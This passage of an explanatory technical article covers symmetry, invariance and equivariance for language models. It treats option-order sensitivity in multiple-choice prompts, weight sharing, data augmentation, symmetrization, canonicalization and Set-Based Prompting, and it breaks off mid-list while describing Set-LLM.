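# Invariance and Equivariance for Language Models: Symmetry Applied to Prompts and Text Rewrites

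## What symmetry, invariance and equivariance mean for a language model

Invariance and equivariance are two ways a function can respect a symmetry. A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input doesn't change the output. It is equivariant if the output changes in a known way that matches the change in the input. For example, software that names the animal in a photograph should be invariant to shifts, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the frame. Software that traces the cat's outline should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline has to move with the cat. Geometric deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds or trains neural networks to have these properties. It is mainly applied to images, molecules and graphs, where the transformations are shifts, rotations and renumberings.

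Text can also be transformed, for example by reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, renaming the variables in a program, or rewording a request. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) lists many experiments in which such changes altered a language model's answer. Whether the mathematics of shifts and rotations applies to these changes depends on what a language model computes and what counts as a transformation of text.

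### What the model computes, and what surrounds it

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To get a longer answer, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, until it draws a stop marker. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model defines a distribution p(y | x) over answers y for each prompt x. Raising a setting called temperature makes the program draw unlikely tokens more often; at a temperature near zero, it almost always draws the most likely token.

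People usually use a language model as part of a system that adds a prompt template (fixed text around the user's words, such as "Answer with a single letter") and a decoding rule, which turns the model's distribution into one reply. The rule may take the most likely answer, draw one at random, or draw twenty and return the most common. Many systems also add tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, whose results go back into the prompt. Any of these layers can break a symmetry that the model has. For example, a decoding rule that breaks ties alphabetically picks option A whenever the model gives all the letters the same probability. So the claim that "the model is invariant" is incomplete unless the writer specifies whether it applies to the distribution, the decoded reply or the whole system.

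### Six orderings of one question

The question "Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Mars." has three options, which can be listed in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. One reordering, g, moves the option at A to B, the option at B to C, and the option at C to A. It changes the list to "A. Mars. B. Venus. C. Mercury."

The six reorderings form a group. A group is a set G with a rule for composing any two of its elements, where gh means "first h, then g", and the rule has to meet four conditions:

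- Closure: if g and h are in G, so is gh.
- Associativity: (gh)k = g(hk).
- Identity: G contains a do-nothing element e, with eg = ge = g.
- Inverse: each g has an undo g⁻¹ in G, with g⁻¹g = gg⁻¹ = e.

The group of all reorderings of n things is called the symmetric group, Sₙ. It has n! elements, so S₃ has six and S₁₀ has 3,628,800. The order in which two reorderings are applied can matter. For example, if g moves the option at A to B, the one at B to C, and the one at C to A, then swapping the options at A and B before applying g exchanges the original options at A and C. Applying g first and then swapping the options at A and B exchanges the original options at B and C.

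S₃ has the same composition table as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which *Geometric Priors* (Bronstein, 2024) shows by numbering the corners. The two reorderings that move every option in a cycle correspond to rotations by 120 and 240 degrees, and the three that swap a pair to reflections.

Some useful sets of reorderings are not groups. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to ignore option order, uses the term "permutation group" for a set of reordered copies of one question. With four options, the set contains the four cyclic shifts and the full reversal. It is not closed, because shifting ABCD to BCDA and then reversing it gives ADCB, which is outside the set. This does not harm the training method, but theorems about groups do not apply to the set.

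A group defines only how its elements compose. Applying them to prompts requires a group action, a rule that gives a new input gx for each g in G and each input x, such that ex = x and g(hx) = (gh)x. The second condition says that applying h and then g to a prompt has the same effect as applying the composite gh. The orbit of x, Gx = {gx : g ∈ G}, is the set of all inputs the group can turn x into. For the planet question, the orbit has six members.

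| Where the options go | A | B | C | Right letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing moves (e) | Venus | Mercury | Mars | B |
| A and B swap | Mercury | Venus | Mars | A |
| B and C swap | Venus | Mars | Mercury | C |
| A and C swap | Mars | Mercury | Venus | B |
| A→B, B→C, C→A (g) | Mars | Venus | Mercury | C |
| A→C, C→B, B→A (g⁻¹) | Mercury | Mars | Venus | A |

### The text stays, the letter moves

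A function f is invariant under G if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G and every input x. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x). On the right-hand side, g acts on outputs, and this action may be quite different from its action on inputs. In the planet example, g rearranges lines of text in the input and changes one letter into another in the output.

The function that returns the text of the right answer is invariant, because that text is "Mercury" in every row of the table. The function that returns the letter of the right answer is equivariant. For the original question, f(x) = B. After the reordering g, the right letter is f(gx) = C. Since g sends B to C, g f(x) is also C, so f(gx) = g f(x). Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group does nothing to the outputs.

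One can also write equivariance as g⁻¹ f(gx) = f(x), which means that asking the reordered question and then undoing the letter change gives the original answer. Tahmasebi and Weber map each letter back in this way before they compare or combine answers. Without this step, a model that replies "B" to all six versions looks perfectly stable, even though it has named Mercury, Venus and Mars twice each and is right a third of the time.

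A language model returns probabilities, so the natural condition on it is p(gy | gx) = p(y | x). If the model gives B a probability of 0.6 in the original question, it has to give C a probability of 0.6 after g. This is stricter than requiring the top answer to stay the same, because the probability of Mercury could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 under some reordering while Mercury remains the most likely answer.

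Sampling makes it harder to compare answers across orderings. Suppose a model gives the three planets probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whatever order they are listed in. Its distribution over planets is exactly invariant, but two independent draws will still disagree 54% of the time, since the chance of a match is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. One changed answer after a reordering is therefore weak evidence that the order mattered. Stronger evidence requires many draws from each version, or a comparison of the probabilities themselves.

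Even a stable output distribution does not show that the computation inside the network is stable. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used short lists of numerical rules, such as F(3) = 7, followed by a query. The researchers shuffled the rules, averaged the model's internal activations over each prompt, and measured how far apart the averages were for different orderings. The order affected the activations but not the answers. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, found something similar for answer options. When the options were reordered, 10.1% of the drift in internal state fell within the directions that decide the answer, compared with 2.2% under paraphrases and changes of view. This matters to anyone who hopes that a stable answer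 comes from a stable computation, though it may not matter to someone who only reads the answers.

### Task, model and weights

The word "symmetry" has three uses in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them.

A symmetry of the task depends only on the correct answers, not on any language model. Let y*(x) be the correct answer to prompt x. Reordering is a symmetry of the planet question because y*(gx) = y*(x) when the answer is a planet, and y*(gx) = g y*(x) when it is a letter. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a chapter of the field's textbook, the GDL Book, likewise defines a symmetry of a learning problem as an invertible map on the inputs that preserves the label.

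A symmetry of the model is a property of the function it computes. The planet question has all six reorderings as symmetries, but a given model may have all of them, some, or only the one that leaves the order unchanged. Tahmasebi and Weber assume that the task is invariant and study what to do when the model is not. An invariant model can still be wrong, as when it answers "Mars" in every ordering. Invariance is a kind of consistency, and it improves accuracy only to the extent that the model is already mostly right.

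A symmetry of the weights is a change g to the network's parameters θ that doesn't change the function the network computes: f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't affect what the network computes. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has a larger family of these symmetries. Its attention layers use the query and key weights only through a product, so multiplying the query weights by the inverse of a matrix and the key weights by the transpose of the same matrix leaves that product unchanged.

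*Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) puts a data symmetry and a weight symmetry together under the heading "Invariance": f(PAPᵀ) = f(A) and f(·, PW₁, W₂Pᵀ) = f(·, W₁, W₂). The permutation P renumbers the nodes of an input graph in the first formula and the network's own neurons in the second. Weight symmetries matter for optimisation and for merging models. They come from the architecture, regardless of training, so they hold equally for a model that ignores option order and for one that changes its answer with every shuffle. Only the symmetries of the task and of the model are relevant to how a prompt's wording affects the answer.

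### From shifted images to text

The GDL Book's *Introduction* credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with an early use of symmetry in machine learning. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they used a theorem on networks invariant to a group to prove limits on what simple networks could learn. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a character-reading network, to be insensitive to position. Yann LeCun and colleagues developed that design into the convolutional network in 1989.

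A convolutional layer slides one small filter across an image and records how well the filter matches at each position. Shift the image five pixels to the right and the same matches turn up five pixels to the right, apart from effects at the edges. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show this in one line. Let f be the image, ψ the filter, ⋆ the sliding match and L_t the shift by t. Then

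[(L_t f) ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)) = [L_t (f ⋆ ψ)](x).

The middle step replaces y with y + t. Shifting and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then shifting, which is equivariance. A typical image classifier stays equivariant through most of its layers and becomes invariant only near the end, when it pools over all positions. Pooling earlier would discard the positions that later layers need to detect arrangements, such as the two eyes above a mouth that make up a face.

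Rotations break the argument, because the image turns and the filter does not. Cohen and Welling repaired it by replacing the shift in the formula with any element of a chosen group, so that the layer compares the image with the filter in every pose the group allows:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

"Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks" tested groups made of shifts and quarter turns, with and without mirror reflections. On a benchmark of rotated handwritten digits, its network reached an error of 2.28%, the best result at the time.

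*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) turned cases like this into a general scheme. It followed the Erlangen Programme of 1872, in which the mathematician Felix Klein proposed classifying geometries by the transformations that preserve what they study. Euclidean geometry, for example, studies lengths and angles, which rotations and translations preserve. *Geometric Deep Learning* classifies neural networks similarly. The designer identifies the domain of the data and its symmetry group, then builds the network from layers that respect the group. The group consists of shifts for a grid of pixels and permutations of the nodes for a graph. The right group also depends on the task. Reflections suit tissue slides because a mirrored slide shows the same tissue, but a mirrored road sign may give a different instruction.

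To apply symmetry to text, we need to find transformations that play the role of rotations. Rotations have two useful properties. They can be composed and inverted, which is why group theory applies to them, and we can tell that a rotation preserves the label without knowing the label. The GDL Book illustrates the second property with an extreme case, in which two images with the same label are swapped and every other image is left alone. This swap is a symmetry of the task, but only someone who already had the labels could have found it. Anyone who knew all such symmetries would need only one labelled example per class and hardly any learning.

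Reordering the planets has both virtues. You don't need to know any astronomy to see that moving Mercury from B to C can't change which planet is closest to the Sun. Researchers have looked for other candidates. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (2023) uses transformations of program code. *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (2022) derives symmetries from lexicons, and credits Kiddon and Domingos (2015) with an earlier theory that treats sameness of meaning as a symmetry of the set of sentences.

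Free rewording is harder to treat as a symmetry, because someone has to judge whether "Which planet orbits nearest the Sun?" asks the same thing as the original question, and "rephrase this politely" has no obvious inverse. *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance* (2024) points out that the equation f(gx) = g f(x) makes sense with a composition rule alone, without the other group conditions. But it also says that equivariance is interesting mainly because group theory supplies tools for building equivariant maps efficiently. A looser collection of rewrites could fit the definition but lose most of those tools.

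## Four ways to make a network respect a symmetry

When transformations form a group, designers have four standard ways to make a network respect them. Weight sharing builds the symmetry into the network's layers. Data augmentation trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of its examples. Symmetrization averages a network's outputs over transformed copies of the input, and canonicalization converts each input to a standard form before passing it to the network. Symmetrization and canonicalization work on a model that is already trained, which matters for language models because most users can't retrain them.

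### Weight sharing

Suppose a layer turns a list of n numbers, x, into another list of n numbers, Wx, where W is an n × n matrix of weights. If shuffling the inputs should shuffle the outputs in the same way, the layer has to satisfy W(Px) = P(Wx) for every x and every permutation matrix P, which is a matrix that reorders a list. This means WP = PW for every P.

Multiplying both sides on the right by Pᵀ, which undoes P, gives W = PWPᵀ. The right-hand side is W with its rows and columns shuffled by the same permutation τ. So the condition on the individual weights is

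W_{τ(i)τ(j)} = W_{ij} for every i, j and τ.

Some permutation moves position 1 to any other position i, so W₁₁ = W_{ii}, and all the weights on the diagonal are equal. Likewise, for any two different positions i and j, some permutation sends 1 to i and 2 to j, so all the weights off the diagonal are equal. No permutation sends a diagonal position to an off-diagonal one, so the two values can differ. Call the off-diagonal value b and the diagonal value a + b. Then

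W = aI + b11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. For n = 3, the rows of W are (a + b, b, b), (b, a + b, b) and (b, b, a + b). The layer has two free weights instead of nine, and it would still have two if n were 100, instead of 10,000. Every matrix of this form works, because 11ᵀ is unchanged when its rows or columns move.

Output i of this layer is axᵢ + b(x₁ + … + xₙ), a multiple of the item plus a multiple of the total. Jegelka and Tahmasebi identify the layer as the building block of Deep Sets, a 2017 architecture for unordered collections. Applying the same nonlinear function to each output separately preserves the symmetry, so designers can stack such layers. Adding up the final outputs makes the whole network invariant.

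Convolution comes from the same condition with a smaller group. If the group contains only shifts that wrap around at the end, τ(i) = i + t (mod n), the condition becomes W_{i+t, j+t} = W_{ij}, so a weight can depend only on the difference j − i. That leaves n free weights w₀, …, wₙ₋₁, and output i is w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁ + … + wₙ₋₁xᵢ₊ₙ₋₁, with positions counted modulo n. This is one filter sliding along the list. There are only n shifts but n! permutations, so shifts impose fewer constraints and leave more weights free.

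Building the symmetry into the architecture guarantees that it holds for every input and every setting of the weights, even random weights before training. But each group needs its own layers, and the restricted network may be unable to express some functions that the task requires. Training also can't correct a wrong choice of group. For example, a digit reader that is invariant to half turns can't learn to tell a 6 from a 9.

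*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer without position information or masks is already equivariant to permutations of its tokens. Language models add position information because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. An attention layer built for multiple-choice questions would have to ignore the order of the options but not the order of the words within each option.

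### Data augmentation

Let L(θ, X) be the error of a network with parameters θ on a training example X. An example includes the right answer, so g acts on the label as well as on the question. Ordinary training minimises the average of L over N examples. Augmented training minimises

R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ_g L(θ, gXᵢ),

which averages over all the transformed copies as well. In practice, the training program draws one random g for each example at each step, which gives the right gradient on average.

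Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, proved that this averaging reduces variance. Let f(X) be any number computed from an example, such as the network's loss on it, and let f̄(X) be the average of f over the orbit of X. If X and gX have the same distribution, then f and f̄ have the same mean, and

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)].

The last term is the average variance within an orbit, and augmentation removes it. Suppose a network has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on the two orders of one question, and 1.0 and 1.4 on the two orders of another. The variance of the four losses is 0.20. Averaging within each question gives 0.4 and 1.2, whose variance is 0.16. The other 0.04 is the variance caused by order alone. Reducing this noise in the training loss makes the fitted parameters depend less on which examples and orders happened to be in the training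 set.

The result assumes that the data distribution is invariant, so that a question is equally likely to appear with its options in any order. Real questions may not meet this assumption. For instance, exam writers often list numerical options from smallest to largest, so a shuffled copy looks unlike anything the model will be given in use. Chen and colleagues show that averaging adds a bias in such cases, which can outweigh the reduction in variance.

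Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees nothing about an individual unseen prompt. It describes how much an estimate varies across random samples of data, and the trained network can still give different answers to x and gx. The average loss can be low even if the loss on a few inputs is large. Answering every training question perfectly in every order does not constrain the network's answers to a question it has never seen.

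*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites proofs that augmented training gives exact equivariance, but only when predictions are averaged over initializations, the random weights from which training starts. Averaging the predictions of enough networks trained from different initializations would cancel the asymmetries, but a deployed model is usually a single network, so these proofs don't guarantee that it is equivariant.

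Some symmetries are easier for a single network to learn than others. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer, with two blocks of one attention head each, to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. It learned invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale from a limited number of transformed copies, and this invariance extended to larger transformations than any in training. Combinations of shifts, rotations and scaling were harder to learn, and transformations that distort angles, such as shears, were harder still.

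The architecture probably made rotation symmetry easy for the network to learn. Attention scores have the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, and when B is a multiple of the identity, they are proportional to ordinary inner products, which rotations preserve. It's unclear whether language models can learn to ignore the order of options as easily, let alone to ignore paraphrasing. Training on paraphrases also requires someone to check that each copy's label is still correct.

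### Symmetrization

Averaging can also happen after training. For a finite group G, the invariant average of a function f is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx).

For outputs that should change with the input, such as letters, the average uses the mapped-back versions:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ f(gx).

To see that f̄ is invariant, apply it to a transformed input hx. Each term becomes f(ghx). As g runs through the group, so does k = gh, hitting each element exactly once, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order and f̄(hx) = f̄(x). The same substitution works for F. Since g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, every term gains a factor of h, which comes out of the sum to give F(hx) = hF(x). (This last step requires h to act linearly on the outputs, as it does when it permutes a list of probabilities.)

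The proof depends on G being a group. The five reorderings used in permutation-aware training aren't a group, so averaging over them generally gives a result that still depends on the order. Averaging over the four cyclic shifts alone gives exact invariance to shifts, but not to swapping two options.

Suppose a model answering a two-option question gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the options in one order and 0.5 with them in the other. Averaging the two gives 0.7 whichever order the user types. The log loss, −ln p, is 0.105 for the first order and 0.693 for the second, with a mean of 0.399. The averaged probability has a lower loss, −ln 0.7 = 0.357. Averaging the probabilities never raises the mean loss, because −ln is convex, which means that its value at an average is never more than the average of its values.

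Averaging still gives a higher loss than the better of the two orders, where the loss was only 0.105, but a lower loss on average than picking an order without knowing which is better. The convexity of the loss doesn't guarantee that averaging preserves accuracy. If the two probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.3, the model would have been right in one of the two orders, but the average of 0.45 makes it wrong in both.

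Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, worked out exactly how much averaging gains under squared error. They split a predictor f into its average f̄ and a remainder f⊥, which averages to zero over every orbit. If the true function respects the symmetry and the distribution of inputs is invariant, then

E‖Y − f(X)‖² − E‖Y − f̄(X)‖² = ‖f⊥‖²,

where the right-hand side is the mean squared size of the remainder. In the example with 0.9 and 0.5, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13, and the averaged prediction has an error of 0.09. The gain is 0.04, the square of 0.2, because each prediction lies 0.2 from their average. The gain is strictly positive unless the model was already symmetric. Earlier theory had mostly given bounds on worst-case error, which left open the possibility that symmetry brought no benefit at all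 on ordinary problems.

Elesedy and Zaidi also calculated the gain for linear regression with invariant targets. With d normally distributed inputs, n > d + 1 training examples and noise of variance σ², the expected gain is

σ² dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions that averaging removes. If the symmetry group contains all permutations of the inputs, dim A = d − 1, since only multiples of the sum survive. With ten inputs, the gain is about 0.47σ² for 30 examples and 0.009σ² for 1,000. At least in this simple model, more data makes built-in symmetry matter less.

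Exact invariance by averaging requires running the model once for each order of the options, which means six runs for a question with three options and 3,628,800 for a question with ten. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer runs but is only approximately invariant. Frame averaging is another compromise. It averages over a small subset of the group, determined by the input.

### Canonicalization

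Canonicalization needs only one run. It uses a function c that sends every member of an orbit to the same member of that orbit, so c(gx) = c(x). The model then computes f(c(x)), which is invariant for any f.

For multiple-choice questions, c can sort the options alphabetically. All six versions of the planet question become "A. Mars. B. Mercury. C. Venus." If the model answers B, the program returns the letter Mercury had in the user's version. The result is exactly equivariant, provided the program can compute the standard form and the decoding rule treats identical prompts identically.

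This makes the model consistent without making it less biased. A model that favors B will now always favor whichever option comes second in the alphabet. In the two-order example, the right answer gets a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, depending on which order is the sorted one. Averaging over both orders would have given 0.7.

Canonicalization can also make a model's output jump when its input changes slightly. Sorting plain numbers is continuous. For example, (5, 3, 3) becomes (3, 3, 5), and the slightly different list (5, 3.01, 3) becomes (3, 3.01, 5), which is close to the first result. Sorting points in the plane can cause a jump. If we sort the points (5, 1), (3, 7) and (3, 8) by their first coordinate, breaking ties by the second, the list begins (3, 7), (3, 8). If we then move (3, 7) to (3.01, 7), the list begins (3, 8), (3.01, 7). The two entries have swapped places, so a network that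 takes the list as input may give a completely different output.

A cleverer sorting rule can't fix this. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that reordering two or more points in two or more dimensions admits no continuous standard form, and it proves similar results for rotations. A simpler case illustrates the idea. Suppose two real numbers are equivalent if they differ by a whole number, and we pick one representative from each class. If we pick the fractional part, it jumps from almost 1 to 0 as the number passes an integer. Every other choice also jumps somewhere, because the classes form a circle and a continuous choice would have to unroll that circle into a line without cutting it.

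Dym and colleagues prove that, for distinct points in two or more dimensions, an equal-weight average over orders is guaranteed to preserve continuity only if it includes all n! permutations. They instead give the permutations unequal weights that vary with the input, so that the average shifts gradually from one order to another. For ten distinct points in the plane, 18 weighted permutations are enough, instead of 3,628,800.

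Prompts are discrete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but sorting has the same weakness. Replacing "Mars" with "the planet Mars" in the planet question changes the sorted order to Mercury, the planet Mars, Venus. This edit to a wrong option moves the right answer from B to A.

Some objects have no usable standard form. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) discusses eigenvectors, lists of numbers used to describe graphs, for which v and −v are equally valid. If v = (1, −1), renumbering the graph's two nodes turns v into −v, so no rule can pick a sign without depending on the numbering. Standard forms for graphs in general are hard to compute. For free rewording, c would have to send every phrasing of a question to the same text, which is much harder than sorting alphabetically.

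### Whether built-in symmetry pays at scale

One view is that a network with plenty of data and computing power might as well learn the symmetry itself. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built in. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced its successor, which predicts raw atom coordinates with a transformer and relies on augmentation instead. Santos-Escriche and colleagues list several later scientific models that made the same change. AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, so its success shows that good results don't require built-in rotational symmetry, but it doesn't show that building it in has no value.

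*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) is a controlled comparison of an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one, both trained to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant model's error was about half as large at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and this advantage didn't change noticeably with scale. When data were scarce, augmentation let the ordinary transformer catch up, given thousands of passes over the same examples. The budgets are counts of theoretical operations, though, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. The largest budget was also about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of the time.

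A year later, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant networks grows with compute. They trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. Each architecture's error fell as a power of compute, C^(−γ), but γ differed between architectures.

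| Architecture | Geometric features | γ | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | unconstrained | 0.14 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | equivariant vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | invariant distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | equivariant higher-order tensors | 0.40 | 60% |

Adding a penalty for asymmetry to the unconstrained network's training loss left γ unchanged, as did averaging its outputs over rotated inputs. On this evidence, neither method is a substitute for building the symmetry into the network.

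Symmetry does not explain the whole spread in the table, however. The bottom three networks all build in rotational symmetry, so the large differences among them must come from something else, such as the richness of the geometric features they can pass between atoms. Moving from the unconstrained network to the simplest equivariant one raises γ only from 0.14 to 0.17. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left canonicalization and frame averaging for later work.

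The measurements from 2026 haven't settled the matter. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) used networks with 1,185 weights and a synthetic task in which labels alternate around a circle in n "petals". Theory predicts that building in the n rotations should cut the data required by a factor of about n. With twelve petals, the symmetric network reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples, while the plain one needed 6,400. Across all values of n, the estimated saving grew as n to the power 1.28, compared with the predicted power of 1. But the more cautious 95% interval for this exponent runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a rerun with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82, so the data are compatible with a saving that doesn't grow with n.

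Adly's clearest result is that networks built around the correct rotations scaled better than networks built around the same number of incorrect ones. It is less certain whether building in the wrong symmetry is worse than building in none.

Adly also reports that augmentation during training failed with three or more petals, but matched the symmetric network exactly once the program also averaged outputs at test time. The failure is weaker evidence against augmentation than it seems, because ordinary augmentation gives each transformed copy its own loss, whereas Adly's version averaged the network's outputs over all the copies and then computed a single loss. That loss depended only on the average output, which would explain why single outputs were unreliable. The exact match is expected, since the two networks perform the same computation when outputs are averaged in both training and testing.

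Other recent findings are mixed. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* found that more constrained models did better on point clouds when the constraint suited the task, and that giving less constrained models extra capacity didn't fully close the gap. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites counterintuitive findings that augmentation can be more accurate when data are scarce, while models with built-in symmetry improve faster as data grow. It calls for more side-by-side comparisons.

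None of these experiments involved language. In the physical tasks, a rotation acts on every training example and on the whole answer, so a network that doesn't have to learn about rotations benefits on every example. Lists whose order doesn't matter make up only part of a language model's training text, and most of the rest depends heavily on order. Even a large advantage in predicting molecular forces is therefore weak evidence that building symmetry into a language model would justify a new architecture and a new training run.

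## Reordering and renaming as exact symmetries of prompts

A transformer is equivariant to permutations of its tokens until position information and an attention mask break the symmetry. A program can undo their effect for part of a prompt, so that the model ignores the order of a list. This doesn't require a new architecture or, in some cases, any training.

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is usually an exact symmetry, meaning that the right answer provably stays the same or changes by a known rule. The exceptions are questions whose options refer to one another. "All of the above" has a different meaning at the top of the list, and "both A and B" may become false if the other options move but the letters stay in place. Group theory applies in full only after someone rules out such cases.

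### Where a transformer gets the order of its tokens

A transformer stores n tokens as a matrix X with one row of numbers per token. The tokens exchange information through self-attention layers. Each of these first computes a score for every pair of tokens,

Z = XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ/√d,

where W_Q and W_K are learned weights and d is a fixed scaling number. The score Z_{ij} controls how much token i draws on token j. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, giving a matrix A. The output is AXW_V, where W_V is a third matrix of learned weights, so each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens.

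Shuffling the tokens replaces X with PX, where P is a permutation matrix. The scores become PXW_Q(PXW_K)ᵀ/√d = PZPᵀ, which are the old scores with their rows and columns moved. Softmax treats each row separately, so A becomes PAPᵀ. The new output is

(PAPᵀ)(PX)W_V = P(AXW_V),

because PᵀP = I. Self-attention is therefore permutation-equivariant, whatever its weights.

Position encodings break this symmetry. GPT-2 adds a different list of numbers to each token depending on its position. Most later models use rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors used to compute each score by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The causal mask also breaks the symmetry by setting A_{ij} to zero whenever token j comes after token i. This lets a model learn to predict each token without seeing it in advance.

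Removing the position encodings doesn't remove all information about token order, because the causal mask also carries it. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a network can reconstruct the whole order from the mask. For example, if the i-th token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, it gives a weight of 1/i to the marker at the start of the text, and the network can compute i from that weight.

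### Set-Based Prompting

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both the position numbers and the mask, but only for passages that the user marks as unordered. They call the method Set-Based Prompting. It leaves the model's weights alone and works in three steps:

1. The user puts special markers around the unordered passages, such as the answer options. The program removes the markers before running the model.
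2. The program gives the first token of every passage the same position number and counts up from there within each passage. The text after the passages continues from the end of the longest one.
3. The program blocks attention between different passages. Tokens in a passage can still see earlier tokens in the same passage and the text before all the passages, and tokens after the passages can see everything before them.

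For a cut-down prompt of four tokens, in which "Venus" and "Mercury" are the unordered passages, the positions and the mask are as follows.

| Token | Position | Sees "?" | Sees "Venus" | Sees "Mercury" | Sees "Answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ? | 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Venus | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mercury | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Answer | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the user types Mercury first, the rows and columns for Venus and Mercury swap, but every token keeps its position number and attends to the same tokens as before.

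McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that reordering the marked passages leaves the attention output of every token unchanged, whether the token is inside a passage or outside. The output for a token is a sum over the tokens it attends to. Each term depends on the contents of the two tokens and their position numbers, none of which change, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The rest of the network processes each token separately, so every token enters the next layer with the same values as before, and the same argument applies at each later layer. The final distribution therefore satisfies p(y | gx) = p(y | x) for every reordering g of the passages. One run of the model covers every ordering, however many options there are.

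The guarantee covers reordering whole passages. If the passages are "A. Venus", "B. Mercury" and "C. Mars", listing them in another order has no effect, but giving Mercury the letter A creates a new passage, "A. Mercury", which the theorem doesn't cover. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore removed the letters and put each option in quotation marks. When they added numbers, accuracy rose for every ordering, probably because the training data included numbered options. Users may have to choose between the guarantee and the format that gives the best accuracy.

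The method also lowers accuracy, by an amount that varies by model. The researchers tested GPT-2 and models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They ran the unmodified models on the 9,741 questions of CommonsenseQA with the options in normal and in reversed order, and counted the share of questions each model got right both times and the share it got right at least once. The accuracy of Set-Based Prompting fell between these two figures for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. This test is easy to pass, because the lower figure counts a question as wrong if the model missed it in either order, so the model's accuracy in each order alone is higher.

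A stricter test used MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, with the options in all 24 possible orders. Set-Based Prompting scored within or above the middle half of the 24 results for the Llama 2 models, but for Llama 3 it scored about as low as the worst order.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the loss. The blocked connections reduce computation, the model can't compare one option with another while reading it, and the repeated position numbers are unlike anything in training. Results from Llama 3 support the last reason. Its instruction-tuned version does better than its base version on ordinary prompts, but the two do about equally well under Set-Based Prompting, so the unfamiliar input seems to cancel the benefit of instruction tuning.

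Two further tests used other kinds of lists. In one, the prompt contained four labelled financial statements and asked for the label of a fifth. Hiding the order of the four examples often gave better accuracy than even the more generous count over two orders. In the other, the answer to a question lay in one of ten documents. Splitting the documents into a few groups and hiding only part of the order worked better than hiding the order of all ten, which fits the view that each step away from familiar input reduces accuracy.

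### Set-LLM

If unfamiliar input causes the loss, training on that kind of input should reduce it. Egressy and Stühmer do this by making four changes to a pretrained model and then fine-tuning it:

1. Remove the ordinary position encodings.
2. Replace the causal mask with one that lets every token in the prompt see every other token in the prompt. The answer still comes out one token at a time.
3. Add position numbers that restart for each element of a set.
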